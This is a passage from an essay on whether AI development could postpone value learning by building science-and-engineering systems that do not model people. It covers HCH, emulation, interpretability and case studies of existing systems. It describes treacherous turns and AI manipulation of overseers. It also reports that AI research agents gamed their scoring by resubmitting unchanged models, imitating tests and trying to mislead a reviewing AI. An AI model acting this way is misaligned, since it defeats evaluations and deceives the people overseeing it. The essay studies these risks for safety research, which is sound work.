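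Postponement already assumes Christiano's point about coordination, since nobody could keep up a wait of decades without it. His point about control is harder to answer. Garrabrant gave the best reply in a written exchange with Shah in 2021. Overseers who can't separate safe thinking about people from dangerous thinking could instead draw a line that excludes all the dangerous kind, along with much that is harmless, and keeps just enough useful thinking to get the world through the period of danger. The AI could think about transistors, scanners and quantum computers, but not about people, agency or the wider world. Overseers might be able to check such a line, though it doesn't repair the AI's motives, as Christiano's argument would require. The plan then depends on whether the thinking inside the line is enough.

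### The toolmaker's reply

An AI that knows nothing about people could still make tools that human researchers use to study values, just as a lens grinder can make a microscope that reveals bacteria without understanding bacteria. This argument holds when the maker can check the tool without knowing much about what people will use it on. A grinder can test a lens on a ruled scale, but nobody has a comparable standard for testing a tool that detects manipulation.

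How far the reply goes therefore depends on the kind of work.

| Work | Examples | What a human-model-free system could do | What people would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No minds involved | Proof search, microscopes, chips | Nearly all of it | State the task, run the laboratory tests, decide which products are safe to release |
| Brains treated as matter | Neuron tracing, genetic statistics | Trace, measure and calculate | Collect data on behavior, and run and check any emulation |
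| Agents in general | Decision theory, how goals arise in networks | At most, prove theorems that people have stated | Find the right concepts and interpret the theorems |
| People in particular | Inferring values, explaining results to a judge | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

The work left to people limits how much time the AI can save. Suppose the AI instantly does 90% of a project that would have taken people 20 years, and people do the rest at their old speed. The project then takes two years. If the AI does only 20%, the project still takes 16 years. Making the AI more capable doesn't help once its share takes no time.

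### Work with no minds involved

In the question session after his 2021 conversation with Shah, Garrabrant suggested tasks that resemble Go. A computer with unlimited power could solve Go by trying every possible game, so the rules alone determine which moves are good and no person has to judge them. He imagined a system that becomes very good at such problems, with developers turning scientific questions into problems it can solve. He thought this might be possible for designing a quantum computer, but didn't know how to get from there to reliable brain-scanning technology.

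For a microscope, a program can simulate the optics and score each design by the smallest detail it resolves. But researchers have to test in the laboratory whether a new stain distorts living tissue, and someone has to decide how much distortion matters. Formal proofs come closer to the ideal, because a proof checker can score every attempt. As with the scheduling assistant, though, people still have to write the specification, and that may be most of the job.

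The system would also have to learn how to reason without copying people. Shah thought this would usually be harder than copying them, because it would take something like evolution, a long search through possible ways of thinking. In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledge that some human mental abilities may be worth reproducing in an AI, and that this may bring in information about human preferences that is hard to remove. Garrabrant replied to Shah that people's theories of good reasoning might be about as useful as examples of their own reasoning, and would reveal much less about them. He accepted that a system that discovered its own way of reasoning might think in an alien way and be harder to understand. That would make it harder to build the inspection tools that STEM AI needs from the start.

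How developers supervise the system also affects how much it learns about people. If they reward it only for results, such as a faster circuit, it learns about circuits, but if they also judge how it reached those results, it learns what its judges consider good reasoning. Shah guessed that judging the process might multiply the information about people in a physics system by ten, though he said he had made the number up. For a marketing system, which already has a lot of such information, he guessed an increase of about 1 percent. Developers who want to keep a STEM AI ignorant of people therefore have to give up some of this kind of oversight, which Shah considered one of the main reasons for optimism.

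Even a product that involves no minds may do more for the race to build larger models than for safety. Cheaper chips probably would, though a better proof checker would probably help safety more. A system that optimizes for technical merit alone therefore can't be trusted to decide what to build.

### Brains treated as matter

Hubinger suggested getting around his own objection by focusing STEM AI on technologies that might help with alignment, such as whole-brain emulation. He thought it "quite unclear" how far this would be possible or would help.

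Tracing neurons through images of brain slices fits the restriction well. The software has to determine whether two gray patches belong to the same cell, which doesn't require modeling what the person believed. Genetic statistics are a less clear case, because a polygenic score for intelligence predicts how people will do on a test, and that is human behavior. But one number per genome would hardly help a system manipulate anyone, so developers could reasonably treat the score as one of the very crude models they permit.

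The later steps toward emulation are harder to classify. Researchers need to know how each neuron responds to its inputs, and an AI could learn this from small samples of tissue. But if it learned to predict all the neurons involved in speech, it would also predict what the person was about to say. Because no single step turns a model of tissue into a model of a person, developers would have to set a limit in advance, perhaps on the number of connected human neurons the AI may simulate. Human researchers would then assemble the parts and run the result.

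An emulation would be the most detailed kind of human model, even if no AI understood it. Emulation therefore provides more people to do alignment work, with the delays and risks already described, but doesn't enable the STEM AI to do that work.

Garrabrant had in mind using such people in HCH, an arrangement with which some alignment researchers hope to answer hard questions. The name comes from Christiano and is short for "Humans Consulting HCH". Hubinger explains HCH through iterated amplification, in which developers repeatedly train a model to imitate a person who has that model's help. With unlimited data, computing power and training time, the model would come to behave like a huge tree of people, each of whom can put questions to others.

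The tree needs a stopping rule. If each person repeats what the next one says, it is consistent for everyone to answer "yes" and also for everyone to answer "no", so the definition doesn't determine an answer. Garrabrant described a remedy in which each question comes with a budget. If each person may consult two others and gives each of them half of the budget, a question with a budget of 8 involves at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 people, because someone with a budget of 1 can't ask anyone. A budget of 1,024 allows up to 2,047 people.

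For now, developers can only approximate HCH by training a model to imitate it, and the model may learn something else instead. With good enough brain scans and enough computing power, they could run a literal HCH made of emulated people, which Garrabrant thought would be much safer than training an imitation. A system that only does science and engineering might supply both technologies. His example was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a brain scanner and run HCH. He called this a silly plan and offered it only to show that a system without human models could in principle lead to something that contains human values.

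In his written version of the plan, while the AI is being developed, people also try to understand agency and optimization well enough to do something safe with unlimited computing power. They run the tree only if they find nothing better. So people still have to find the theory. Garrabrant worried that the plan's lack of realism distracted from the question he cared about, which was what researchers should do if they don't rely on human models.

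The audience at the question session doubted that the tree would work, even with Jupiter as its computer. One participant suggested that if someone asked it a trivial question, such as whether it likes bananas, a well-meaning person inside the tree with vast resources might send back advice on saving lives instead. Shah answered that the developers would then have chosen the wrong person, since they want someone who tries to do what the user asks. Garrabrant added that a person deep inside the tree who gets a small chemistry problem can help the world most by solving it, because anything else only adds noise. The participant still expected almost anyone who reflected for long enough to put the best outcome ahead of the instructions.

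Others feared that a large tree would favor ideas that spread easily from person to person, whether or not they are true. Hubinger mentions the same danger, and also asks whether a tree of people can reproduce a flash of insight or only solve problems that someone can break into smaller ones. These doubts are about the people in the tree and how they work together, so better scanners and computers would not remove them.

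A simpler proposal from the session was to skip the tree and let emulated safety researchers live and work in a virtual village for a hundred years while five minutes pass outside. They would have to run about 10 million times faster than living people. The Fudan University simulation ran 120 times slower than a living brain, so the proposal would need a simulation more than a billion times faster, with the accurate wiring that this one lacked. Emulations running at ordinary speed couldn't fit a century into an afternoon, but they might still be useful, since a thousand copies of a good researcher could divide up the work.

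### Agents in general

Decision theory studies how any agent, human or not, should choose. A theorem in this field applies to people only as far as they fit its assumptions, and it contains no information about what anyone wants. Read literally, a ban on human models therefore permits an AI to work on decision theory. This would be a large exception, because a better theory of agents is one of the tools that postponement is supposed to wait for. A participant in the question session suggested that such a theory might be all that AI safety requires.

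The same participant saw the danger that an AI that understands agents might attack whoever is running it without knowing that they are human. It would only need to work out that some agent controls its surroundings and may stand in its way. In what alignment researchers call a treacherous turn, an AI behaves well while others can still stop it and turns on them when they no longer can. Knowledge of human psychology makes this easier, but the basic strategy follows from the general theory of agents.

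Garrabrant said that thinking about agents in general was already scary, though less so than thinking about people. Shah broadly agreed, saying that developers should probably forbid reasoning about agency in general if they want to exclude all reasoning that an AI could use to plan or execute a treacherous turn. On Arbital, Yudkowsky similarly wanted to keep the genie from modeling distant superintelligences and alien civilizations. An AI could hardly work on a general theory of powerful agents for long without considering such cases.

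Developers may not be able to keep agency out of a system. A system that solves difficult problems has to decide which approach to try next and when to give up, and these are choices in pursuit of a goal. Garrabrant hoped that a system could direct its own effort in this way without representing itself as an agent, but he was very unsure. If every powerful problem solver has to reason about agents, a system that avoids doing so will be too weak to help.

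An AI that does not model people might still help with some of the theory if people stated theorems about agents in a formal language and gave it only the symbols. Proving which strategies are stable in a game is ordinary mathematics and doesn't require modeling the variables as players. A few such theorems would probably be harmless, but a system that proves thousands of them may learn what they have in common. The gain would also be limited. MIRI's record suggests that theorists working on values and error tolerance lacked good concepts more than proofs, and an AI given only symbols can't help them choose concepts.

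Interpretability has the same problem, because the networks that researchers most want to understand are language models, which contain many models of people. A human-model-free system could search for patterns in a network's activations and measure how well those patterns reconstruct the activations, but it couldn't recognize that one pattern represents a user's fear of embarrassment. Without language models, people would have to write such descriptions themselves. One person describing a feature a minute, for eight hours a day and 240 days a year, would need about 260 years to describe the 30 million features that Anthropic found in Claude 3 Sonnet, so a few hundred people could finish in a year. If a model has a billion concepts, one person would need about 8,700 years.

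Under Yudkowsky's wider restriction, the AI could do even less of this, since another AI system may also count as a mind. Limiting an AI's insight into minds protects people, but it also slows the development of the tool that would let them see how AI systems work.

### People in particular

Under this restriction, people must still do the work that defines value learning. They have to collect evidence about what others want, choose the assumptions that separate wishes from mistakes, and decide what to do when someone's answers conflict. A system that doesn't model people could fit a curve to unlabeled numbers from a survey, but it couldn't suggest that respondents had misunderstood a question.

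On Arbital, Yudkowsky considered an exception that would let the AI have a more sophisticated model of some of its programmers' intentions, as long as the model wasn't good enough for the AI to manipulate them. This would help the AI understand its instructions. But for this to be safe, the developers would have to know how much insight into a person is enough to manipulate her, which is close to the distinction Garrabrant thought no overseer could draw.

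The restriction also affects how the system reports its results. A good explanation depends on what the listener already knows and where she is likely to go wrong, so anyone who gives one needs a model of her. A system without such a model can still produce a blueprint or a formal proof. This may be enough for a chip, because engineers can build it and measure its speed. But researchers have to understand a new theory of agents before they can judge whether it describes the systems they are worried about, and a proof of 10,000 lines with no commentary might take them years to absorb.

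Developers could try to read the explanation out of the system instead of asking for it. Hubinger describes a separate proposal of this kind, called microscope AI. Developers train a model to predict some body of data, check that it isn't pursuing any goal, and study its internals to find out what it has learned about the data. People then make the decisions themselves. The model doesn't need to represent the people who study it, so the method seems to suit a human-model-free system well. But it requires excellent interpretability tools, which are among the things the system was supposed to help build.

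The lack of explanations also has an advantage. If developers train a system to satisfy a judge, they can easily measure whether it persuaded her, but often can't measure whether it helped her find the truth. A system that can't tailor its case to its audience has to rely more on the merits of the design, a benefit that independent audits are meant to preserve. Developers would lose some of this benefit if they made the system a helpful teacher.

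### Testing the tools

Researchers would also have to test any tool for telling service from manipulation, and they couldn't test it on systems that don't model people, because those systems do neither. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes a milder version of this problem. Measures of an AI's side effects don't rely on human models, but they make most sense for agents that act directly in the world, and such agents will probably need to model people.

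The audit example gives an idea of how many test systems this would take. The developer there needed a check that clears at most 1.4 percent of the bad candidates that look good. To show this with 95 percent confidence, testers would have to try the check on at least 213 independent candidates of this kind and see it catch them all, because a check that clears 1.4 percent has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 213. If it missed any, they would need more candidates. During a strict ban on human models, testers would have no such candidates to use.

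One answer is to keep today's language models for research, much as laboratories keep samples of a virus. This weakens the idea of a period without human models. At the end of the wait, the tools would also still have to work on a value learner more capable than any of the stored models.

Researchers could also build artificial agents with known preferences. For example, they could simulate a thousand commuters, give some of them a strong wish for a seat, add habits and mistakes, and check whether a value learner recovers the wishes. In one respect this is better than a test on people, because the experimenters know the right answer. Kumar and Garrabrant make a similar suggestion, that an algorithm could replace the human source of feedback. But the simulated commuters make only the mistakes that someone thought to program. A method that passes may still fail on people, just as tools that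 find planted flaws in language models may miss natural ones.

Together these answers meet much of the objection, provided that postponement allows research on existing language models. A complete ban would leave researchers only the artificial agents to work with, and the first real test would come after the postponement ended.

### What a value learner would do for itself

Postponement may also give up help that developers can get only from a value learner. A system that aims to do what people prefer, and knows it is unsure what that is, will do better if it understands their preferences better. It therefore has a reason of its own to improve its value learning, without developers adding that as a separate goal. A STEM AI has no such reason, however capable it becomes.

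A value learner that is also a good scientist would know that its theory of what people want, like every theory, works only within certain limits. If it considers a plan whose effects are unlike anything people have experienced, it can't rely on its predictions of whether they will like the result. It should then assume that its mistakes are more likely to do harm than good, and hold back until it has learned more. It might not take long to find out which side effects people would accept from a cure for cancer, but finding out how they would want AI to take over the work of government could take far longer. The need to understand people would thus slow the system down in the cases where its power exceeded its knowledge, and surveying people might delay it more than working out the physics.

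This would be a valuable property, but it depends on the system starting with the right goal and assumptions. A system that aims for people's approval, rather than what they would want on reflection, also has a reason to study them, and studying them will make it better at winning approval. By Armstrong and Mindermann's result, more research into behavior also cannot correct a learner whose assumptions about people's wishes and mistakes are wrong.

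The caution isn't automatic either. It requires the system to keep track of several theories and their limits, and to allow for possibilities that none of them covers. One proponent of the argument admits to not knowing how to get all this from a neural network using current training methods alone. Without the caution, a value learner may experiment on people to learn more about them, or change their preferences because that is easier than discovering them.

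Developers would have little reason to postpone value learning if they already knew how to give a powerful system the right starting point and enough caution. Without that knowledge, the system's interest in studying people is as much a danger as a help. The argument against postponement is more convincing for weak systems with small tasks. A scheduling assistant that asks its user before moving her lunch, and learns from the answer, can do little damage when it is wrong. Researchers could also learn from its mistakes where their assumptions about people fail, and a strict postponement would deprive them of that evidence while they can still collect it at little risk.

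## What systems with little or no human modeling have built

Several AI systems already do useful scientific work with almost no information about people. How much they have depends mostly on what they learned from. Some systems learned by playing against themselves, others from physical measurements, and language models from human writing. So far, the systems with the least information about people have helped most with brain mapping and formal proof. They have helped little with interpretability and hardly at all with the theory of values and agents.

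### Proteins and neurons

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, is a well-known example. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and its shape largely determines what it does. AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had measured over several decades and from the amino acid sequences of related proteins, data that contain nothing about what anyone believes or wants. In a blind contest in 2020, its predictions for most proteins were about as accurate as laboratory measurements.

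AlphaFold supports Garrabrant's claim that an AI can do valuable science without modeling humans, at least when people have already chosen the problem, measured example structures and agreed on how to score a predicted shape. But AlphaFold has not directly advanced any of the four tools. It might help emulation researchers design proteins that label neurons, though this is speculative.

Networks that trace neurons have done more. They learn from microscope images of brain slices, including examples in which people have outlined each cell. The outlines show where someone thought one cell ended and the next began, which reveals very little about that person. These networks are a main reason Schons expects a mouse connectome to take far less time and money than the Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023.

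People still have to check the results, because a network sometimes splits one neuron into pieces or merges two into one. Even rare mistakes add up along a branching cell. If a neuron has 1,000 points where the tracing could go wrong, and the network gets each one right 99.9 percent of the time, it will trace the whole neuron correctly only 37 percent of the time. With a tenth as many mistakes, it would do so 90 percent of the time.

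The software would have to take over nearly all the checking to bring the cost of mapping a human brain down to Schons's target of one cent per neuron. It could do this without learning about minds, because the task is still to tell one cell from another.

### How much AlphaProof owes to human writing

AlphaProof, also from Google DeepMind, proves mathematical theorems in Lean. It proposes one step at a time, and Lean carries out the step and returns what remains to be proved, so no person judges whether a proof is convincing. The system loses one point for each step, so it learns to look for short proofs.

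This sounds like a system that needs nothing from people, but AlphaProof starts from a large amount of human text. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, describe four stages of training:

1. A network with 3 billion parameters learned to predict the next token in about 300 billion tokens of computer code and mathematical writing.
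2. It learned to imitate about 300,000 steps from Lean proofs that people had written.
3. A separate language model, based on Google's Gemini, translated about a million problems from ordinary mathematical language into some 80 million formal statements.
4. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove these statements and learned from its own attempts.

Most of AlphaProof's strength came from the last stage of its training, but Hubert and colleagues call the first stage an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller set of formal proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, AlphaProof solved three of the five problems outside geometry, including the hardest in the competition. Together with a second program for geometry, it scored the equivalent of a silver medal. AlphaProof needed days of computing, far longer than the contestants had.

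Whether AlphaProof counts as a system without human models depends on how strict the ban on human modeling is. Mathematical writing shows something about how mathematicians think, but little about what they want. The translator is a bigger problem because it is a general language model, but it is no longer needed once the formal statements exist. Developers who wanted to postpone value learning could keep the 80 million statements and train new provers on them. They would not need to check the translations, since a mistranslated problem is still a valid exercise.

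AlphaProof advanced formal methods by making it easier to find proofs of statements that people had already formalized. General models have since gone much further. The ten results OpenAI published in August 2026 came from a general model and settled research problems rather than competition problems. Learning from human text evidently doesn't prevent a system from finding proofs, and may well help.

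### Teaching AlphaZero's chess to grandmasters

AlphaZero learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. It is the purest example here of a powerful system built without human data. But it chooses a move by searching through the replies of an opponent who is trying to win, so it still represents something about agents, if only about players who follow the rules of chess.

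AlphaZero can't explain its moves, so Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried to extract its ideas and teach them to people. They compared the line of play that AlphaZero preferred in a position with a worse line it had considered. They then looked for a pattern v in the network's activations that was at least as strong along the preferred line at every move t:

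v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t).

Here z⁺ and z⁻ are the activations along the preferred line and the worse line. The method chooses the pattern with the smallest total weight that satisfies this condition, which tends to rely on few activations. With the inequality reversed, it finds ideas that AlphaZero's play avoids, such as losing a piece.

Many patterns pass this test without being useful ideas. The researchers therefore took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating a pattern, trained it on some of these positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6 percent of the candidates. A second filter kept only patterns that fitted AlphaZero's own games better than human games, which removed 27.1 percent of the rest. About 17 or 18 of every 1,000 candidates remained.

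Four grandmasters, three of them rated above 2700, then tried to solve puzzles based on the surviving ideas. They studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct afterward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
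| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four grandmasters improved, together solving 13 of 52 puzzles before studying and 24 of 52 afterward. But each attempted only a few puzzles per round, 12 for the first three and 16 for the fourth, and the fourth improved by only one puzzle.

The experiment also had no control group of grandmasters who solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's analysis. The second set may have been easier, or the players may just have become used to the kind of position in the puzzles. The test on the earlier version of AlphaZero did include a control, in which training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less than training on positions that illustrated the idea. Teaching sometimes failed with people. One grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before studying the idea behind it, then missed the move in a later puzzle based on the same idea.

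The experiment partly answers the worry that a system without human models can't explain its results. AlphaZero had no model of the grandmasters it was used to teach. The researchers chose the examples and used a weaker version of AlphaZero as a stand-in for a student, and the grandmasters worked out what the examples had in common. This is close to Hubinger's microscope AI.

Learning a new idea from an AI system is much easier in chess than it would be in alignment research. Grandmasters have spent their lives learning from chess positions, and they can play out a suggested line to see why it works. The researchers could also use AlphaZero's moves as the right answers. If a system offered a new idea about agents, nobody would have right answers to check it against, and few people would have comparable practice in recognizing a good idea from examples.

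### Whether interpretability methods carry over

Some interpretability methods work on both language models and systems like AlphaZero. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from the network's activations, although the network was trained without human games. A method that searched for patterns without using predefined concepts also found several that people could interpret. Steering also works on AlphaZero. When Schut and colleagues strengthened the pattern for a known chess theme, AlphaZero solved more puzzles on that theme.

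These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to inspect a STEM AI. A system can evidently develop some human concepts without learning them from people, so overseers wouldn't have to decode an entirely alien way of thinking. They would still have trouble with the concepts it doesn't share with people, as the low survival rate of the candidate ideas suggests.

Methods developed for AlphaZero are harder to apply to language models. The search for new chess ideas relies on AlphaZero's own ranking of possible continuations, and a language model has no such ranking for most of what it writes. Researchers could instead use pairs of better and worse answers, but someone would have to judge which is better, and the method might then find what pleases the judge. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), the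 journal version of the study, suggests that the approach could work for other systems but reports no test of this.

The teaching test may be the most useful part to reuse. Researchers who find a feature in a language model could check whether examples of it help a weaker model do something new. This is stricter than checking whether the feature has a plausible description, since even partly random autoencoders can produce features that do.

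Some of the best recent tools for interpreting language models would lose much of their value on a system without language. On a chess network, the Jacobian lens would give moves instead of words. Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders also depend on a model that can describe activations in words. Researchers could attach such a model to a STEM AI, but the model would have to learn to describe thoughts that may have no ordinary names. Excluding data about people from a system's training may therefore make the system harder to interpret.

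### What language models can do for alignment research

Language models have recently done alignment research with a measurable goal. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten known failures to correct in small, openly available models. These included deception, revealing private information, and sycophancy (here, giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes, checked its score and tried again.

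The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved on each of three to five tests:

closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline).

If the untrained model scores 0.6 and the trained one 0.8, the method has closed half the gap to 1.0. The researchers combined the tests with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one test score unimproved scored zero overall. The agents couldn't see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly weakened the model in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

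For all ten failures, the agents' top-scoring method also improved the model on a test the agents didn't know about. Methods the researchers selected for more testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. They usually still worked when another AI spent several turns trying to provoke the bad behavior.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers couldn't see a score and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts whose scores varied somewhat by chance. But an agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a person.

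In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours producing training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65 percent on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. Sonnet 5 had used the same kind of audit to choose its data, so the score is weak evidence about failures outside the ten.

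A system without human models could have done very little of this. Nearly all the failures concern what a model says or does to people, and the agents corrected them largely by producing suitable text. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own answers in which it didn't give in. The survey of earlier research also seems to have helped, since the agents closed 29.4 percent of the sycophancy gap with it and 20.7 percent without it, though each figure comes from a single run.

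Chen and colleagues restricted either the agents' data or their mathematical training objective and found that the objective mattered, which leaves more room for a system that knows nothing about people. Such a system might be able to search for better objectives if people gave it stored language models, prepared data and an automatic score. It would receive only the scores, and people would have to make sure that these still measured sycophancy.

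The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 cases they resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a lucky score. In ten they built training data that imitated the tests, and in eight they tried to mislead the AI that reviewed their proposals (some attempts involved more than one of these). One agent planned to vary the wording of forbidden material so that it could defend the material as generic. This is a small example of the danger Kumar and Garrabrant saw in a system that has a model of its judge. But the most common kind of cheating, resubmitting until the score is lucky, was also the only kind that worked. It requires no knowledge of anyone, so keeping people out of the training data would not have stopped it.

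### Where the agents failed

Open-ended research went much worse. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an agent running on Opus 4.8 the main question from each of two unpublished papers. The agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional computing for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded its work on a six-point scale, as they would for a leading conference. One gave it a 2 and the other a 1, and both rejected it.

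The agents handled the engineering almost without help. They repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and reviewed the literature well enough to impress the authors. They began with sensible hypotheses but dropped the ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers repeatedly pointed out serious flaws, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent.

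Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had done the work. A repeat of one project with another company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had similar problems, but stronger models have appeared since. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

The two questions differ in how much they involve people. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect that a table of data no longer resembles the data a model was trained on. The second can be studied without knowing anything about human minds, yet the paper on it received the lower grade. With only two papers, this could easily be chance. But in both projects, the agents lacked judgment about which experiments are worth doing and when to start over. A system without human models would need that judgment too, and would have to acquire it without studying how good researchers work.

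### Experiment, proof and judgment

The difference between these two studies fits a division in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), which sorts research by how people can check it. People check "number go up" research by seeing whether a clear measure improves. "Normal science" relies on experiments that need interpretation, or on mathematics. "Conceptual research" covers work that people can check only by thinking and arguing about it, such as philosophy or predictions about the distant future. These categories can be regrouped by whether people check the work by experiment, by proof, or by judgment alone.

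The division depends on how well people can check the work, not on how much insight it requires. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, but Carlsmith counts it as science because people could test its predictions and check its mathematics. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating such work and a much weaker one in fields where they have only arguments to go on.

| How people check the work | What systems with little human modeling have done or could do | What language models have done or could do |
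|---|---|---|
| Experiment with a clear score | Predict proteins, trace neurons, perhaps search for training objectives | Correct known failures in other models |
| Experiment that needs interpretation | Make measurements for people to interpret | Do the engineering, but judge poorly what to try next |
| Proof | Prove statements that people have formalized | Solve research problems and help write the formal statements |
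| Human judgment alone | Almost nothing | Propose theories and arguments that may be more persuasive than sound |

The bottom row is a problem for postponement. When people can check a result by experiment or proof, it matters less whether the system knows how to please them, because the check can expose errors. A system that doesn't know what convinces people would be most valuable when they have only their own judgment to rely on, but that is also the kind of work in which it can help least. Much of the theory of values and agents is currently work of this kind.

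Carlsmith would deal with this by automating experimental alignment research first and using it to find better ways of checking the rest. For example, researchers could keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data, then test whether physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory themselves, can recover those results with the model's help. Methods that pass such tests might also help people judge arguments about alignment, although philosophy offers fewer agreed answers to test them on.

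He also considers the objection that alignment research makes AI systems think about dangerous subjects such as human psychology, and grants that narrower scientific work is safer in this respect. But training a system that had never encountered these subjects would be very different from current training, and he thinks the added risk of using ordinary models is worth taking. He says, though, that if people could hold back AI development for very long, it would probably make sense to get as far as possible with the labor they trust most, which at first would plausibly be human.

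### A comparison with and without human models

The cases above don't show what developers lose or gain by leaving out human models. AlphaFold and AlphaZero became famous because they succeeded, and their problems came with plentiful data or a clear score. No otherwise identical system with human models attempted the same tasks. The systems also differ in size, computing power and purpose, so comparing a theorem prover with a chatbot reveals little about the effect of human models.

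Researchers could isolate that effect by filtering training data. In 2025, a team that included EleutherAI, an open research group, and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from a training dataset and trained language models on the rest. The models lacked that knowledge and kept their other abilities, but they could still use the missing information when someone supplied it in a prompt. A model trained without text about people might likewise learn about its overseers from whatever they gave it to read. Text about people would also be much harder to filter out, because it is far more common than text about dangerous biology.

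A fair test would need three models of the same size, trained with the same amount of computing. The first would train on ordinary text. For the second, researchers would remove text about what people think, want and do. For the third, they would remove an equal amount of text at random, to show how much of any difference comes from training on less text. They would then have to confirm that the second model is worse at predicting people's choices.

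All three models would attempt the same tool-building task, which could be scored without human judgment. The artificial data from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* would suit this because its true features are known. Each model would try to design a better method of finding those features, and its score would be the share that the method recovered. *Training AI to do alignment research we don’t already know how to do* suggests withholding several years of alignment research and seeing how much of it a model can rediscover, which researchers could adapt as a broader task. A commenter on that essay warns that strict limits on a model's knowledge may cripple it for many kinds of research, and comparing the three models would show how large this effect is.

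The experiment should also measure the supposed benefit, a more independent audit. Each model would produce designs whose quality the experimenters can establish but human judges can't, and the experimenters would count how many of the bad designs the judges approve. If the true approval rates were 10 and 60 percent, as in the transit example, about 13 bad designs from each model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance. If the rates were 10 and 20 percent, it would take about 200 from each.

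The main practical difficulty is scale. Models cheap enough to train three times may be too weak to improve any tool, or to learn what pleases a judge. All three would then perform about equally badly, and the experiment would provide no evidence about the systems that postponement is meant for.
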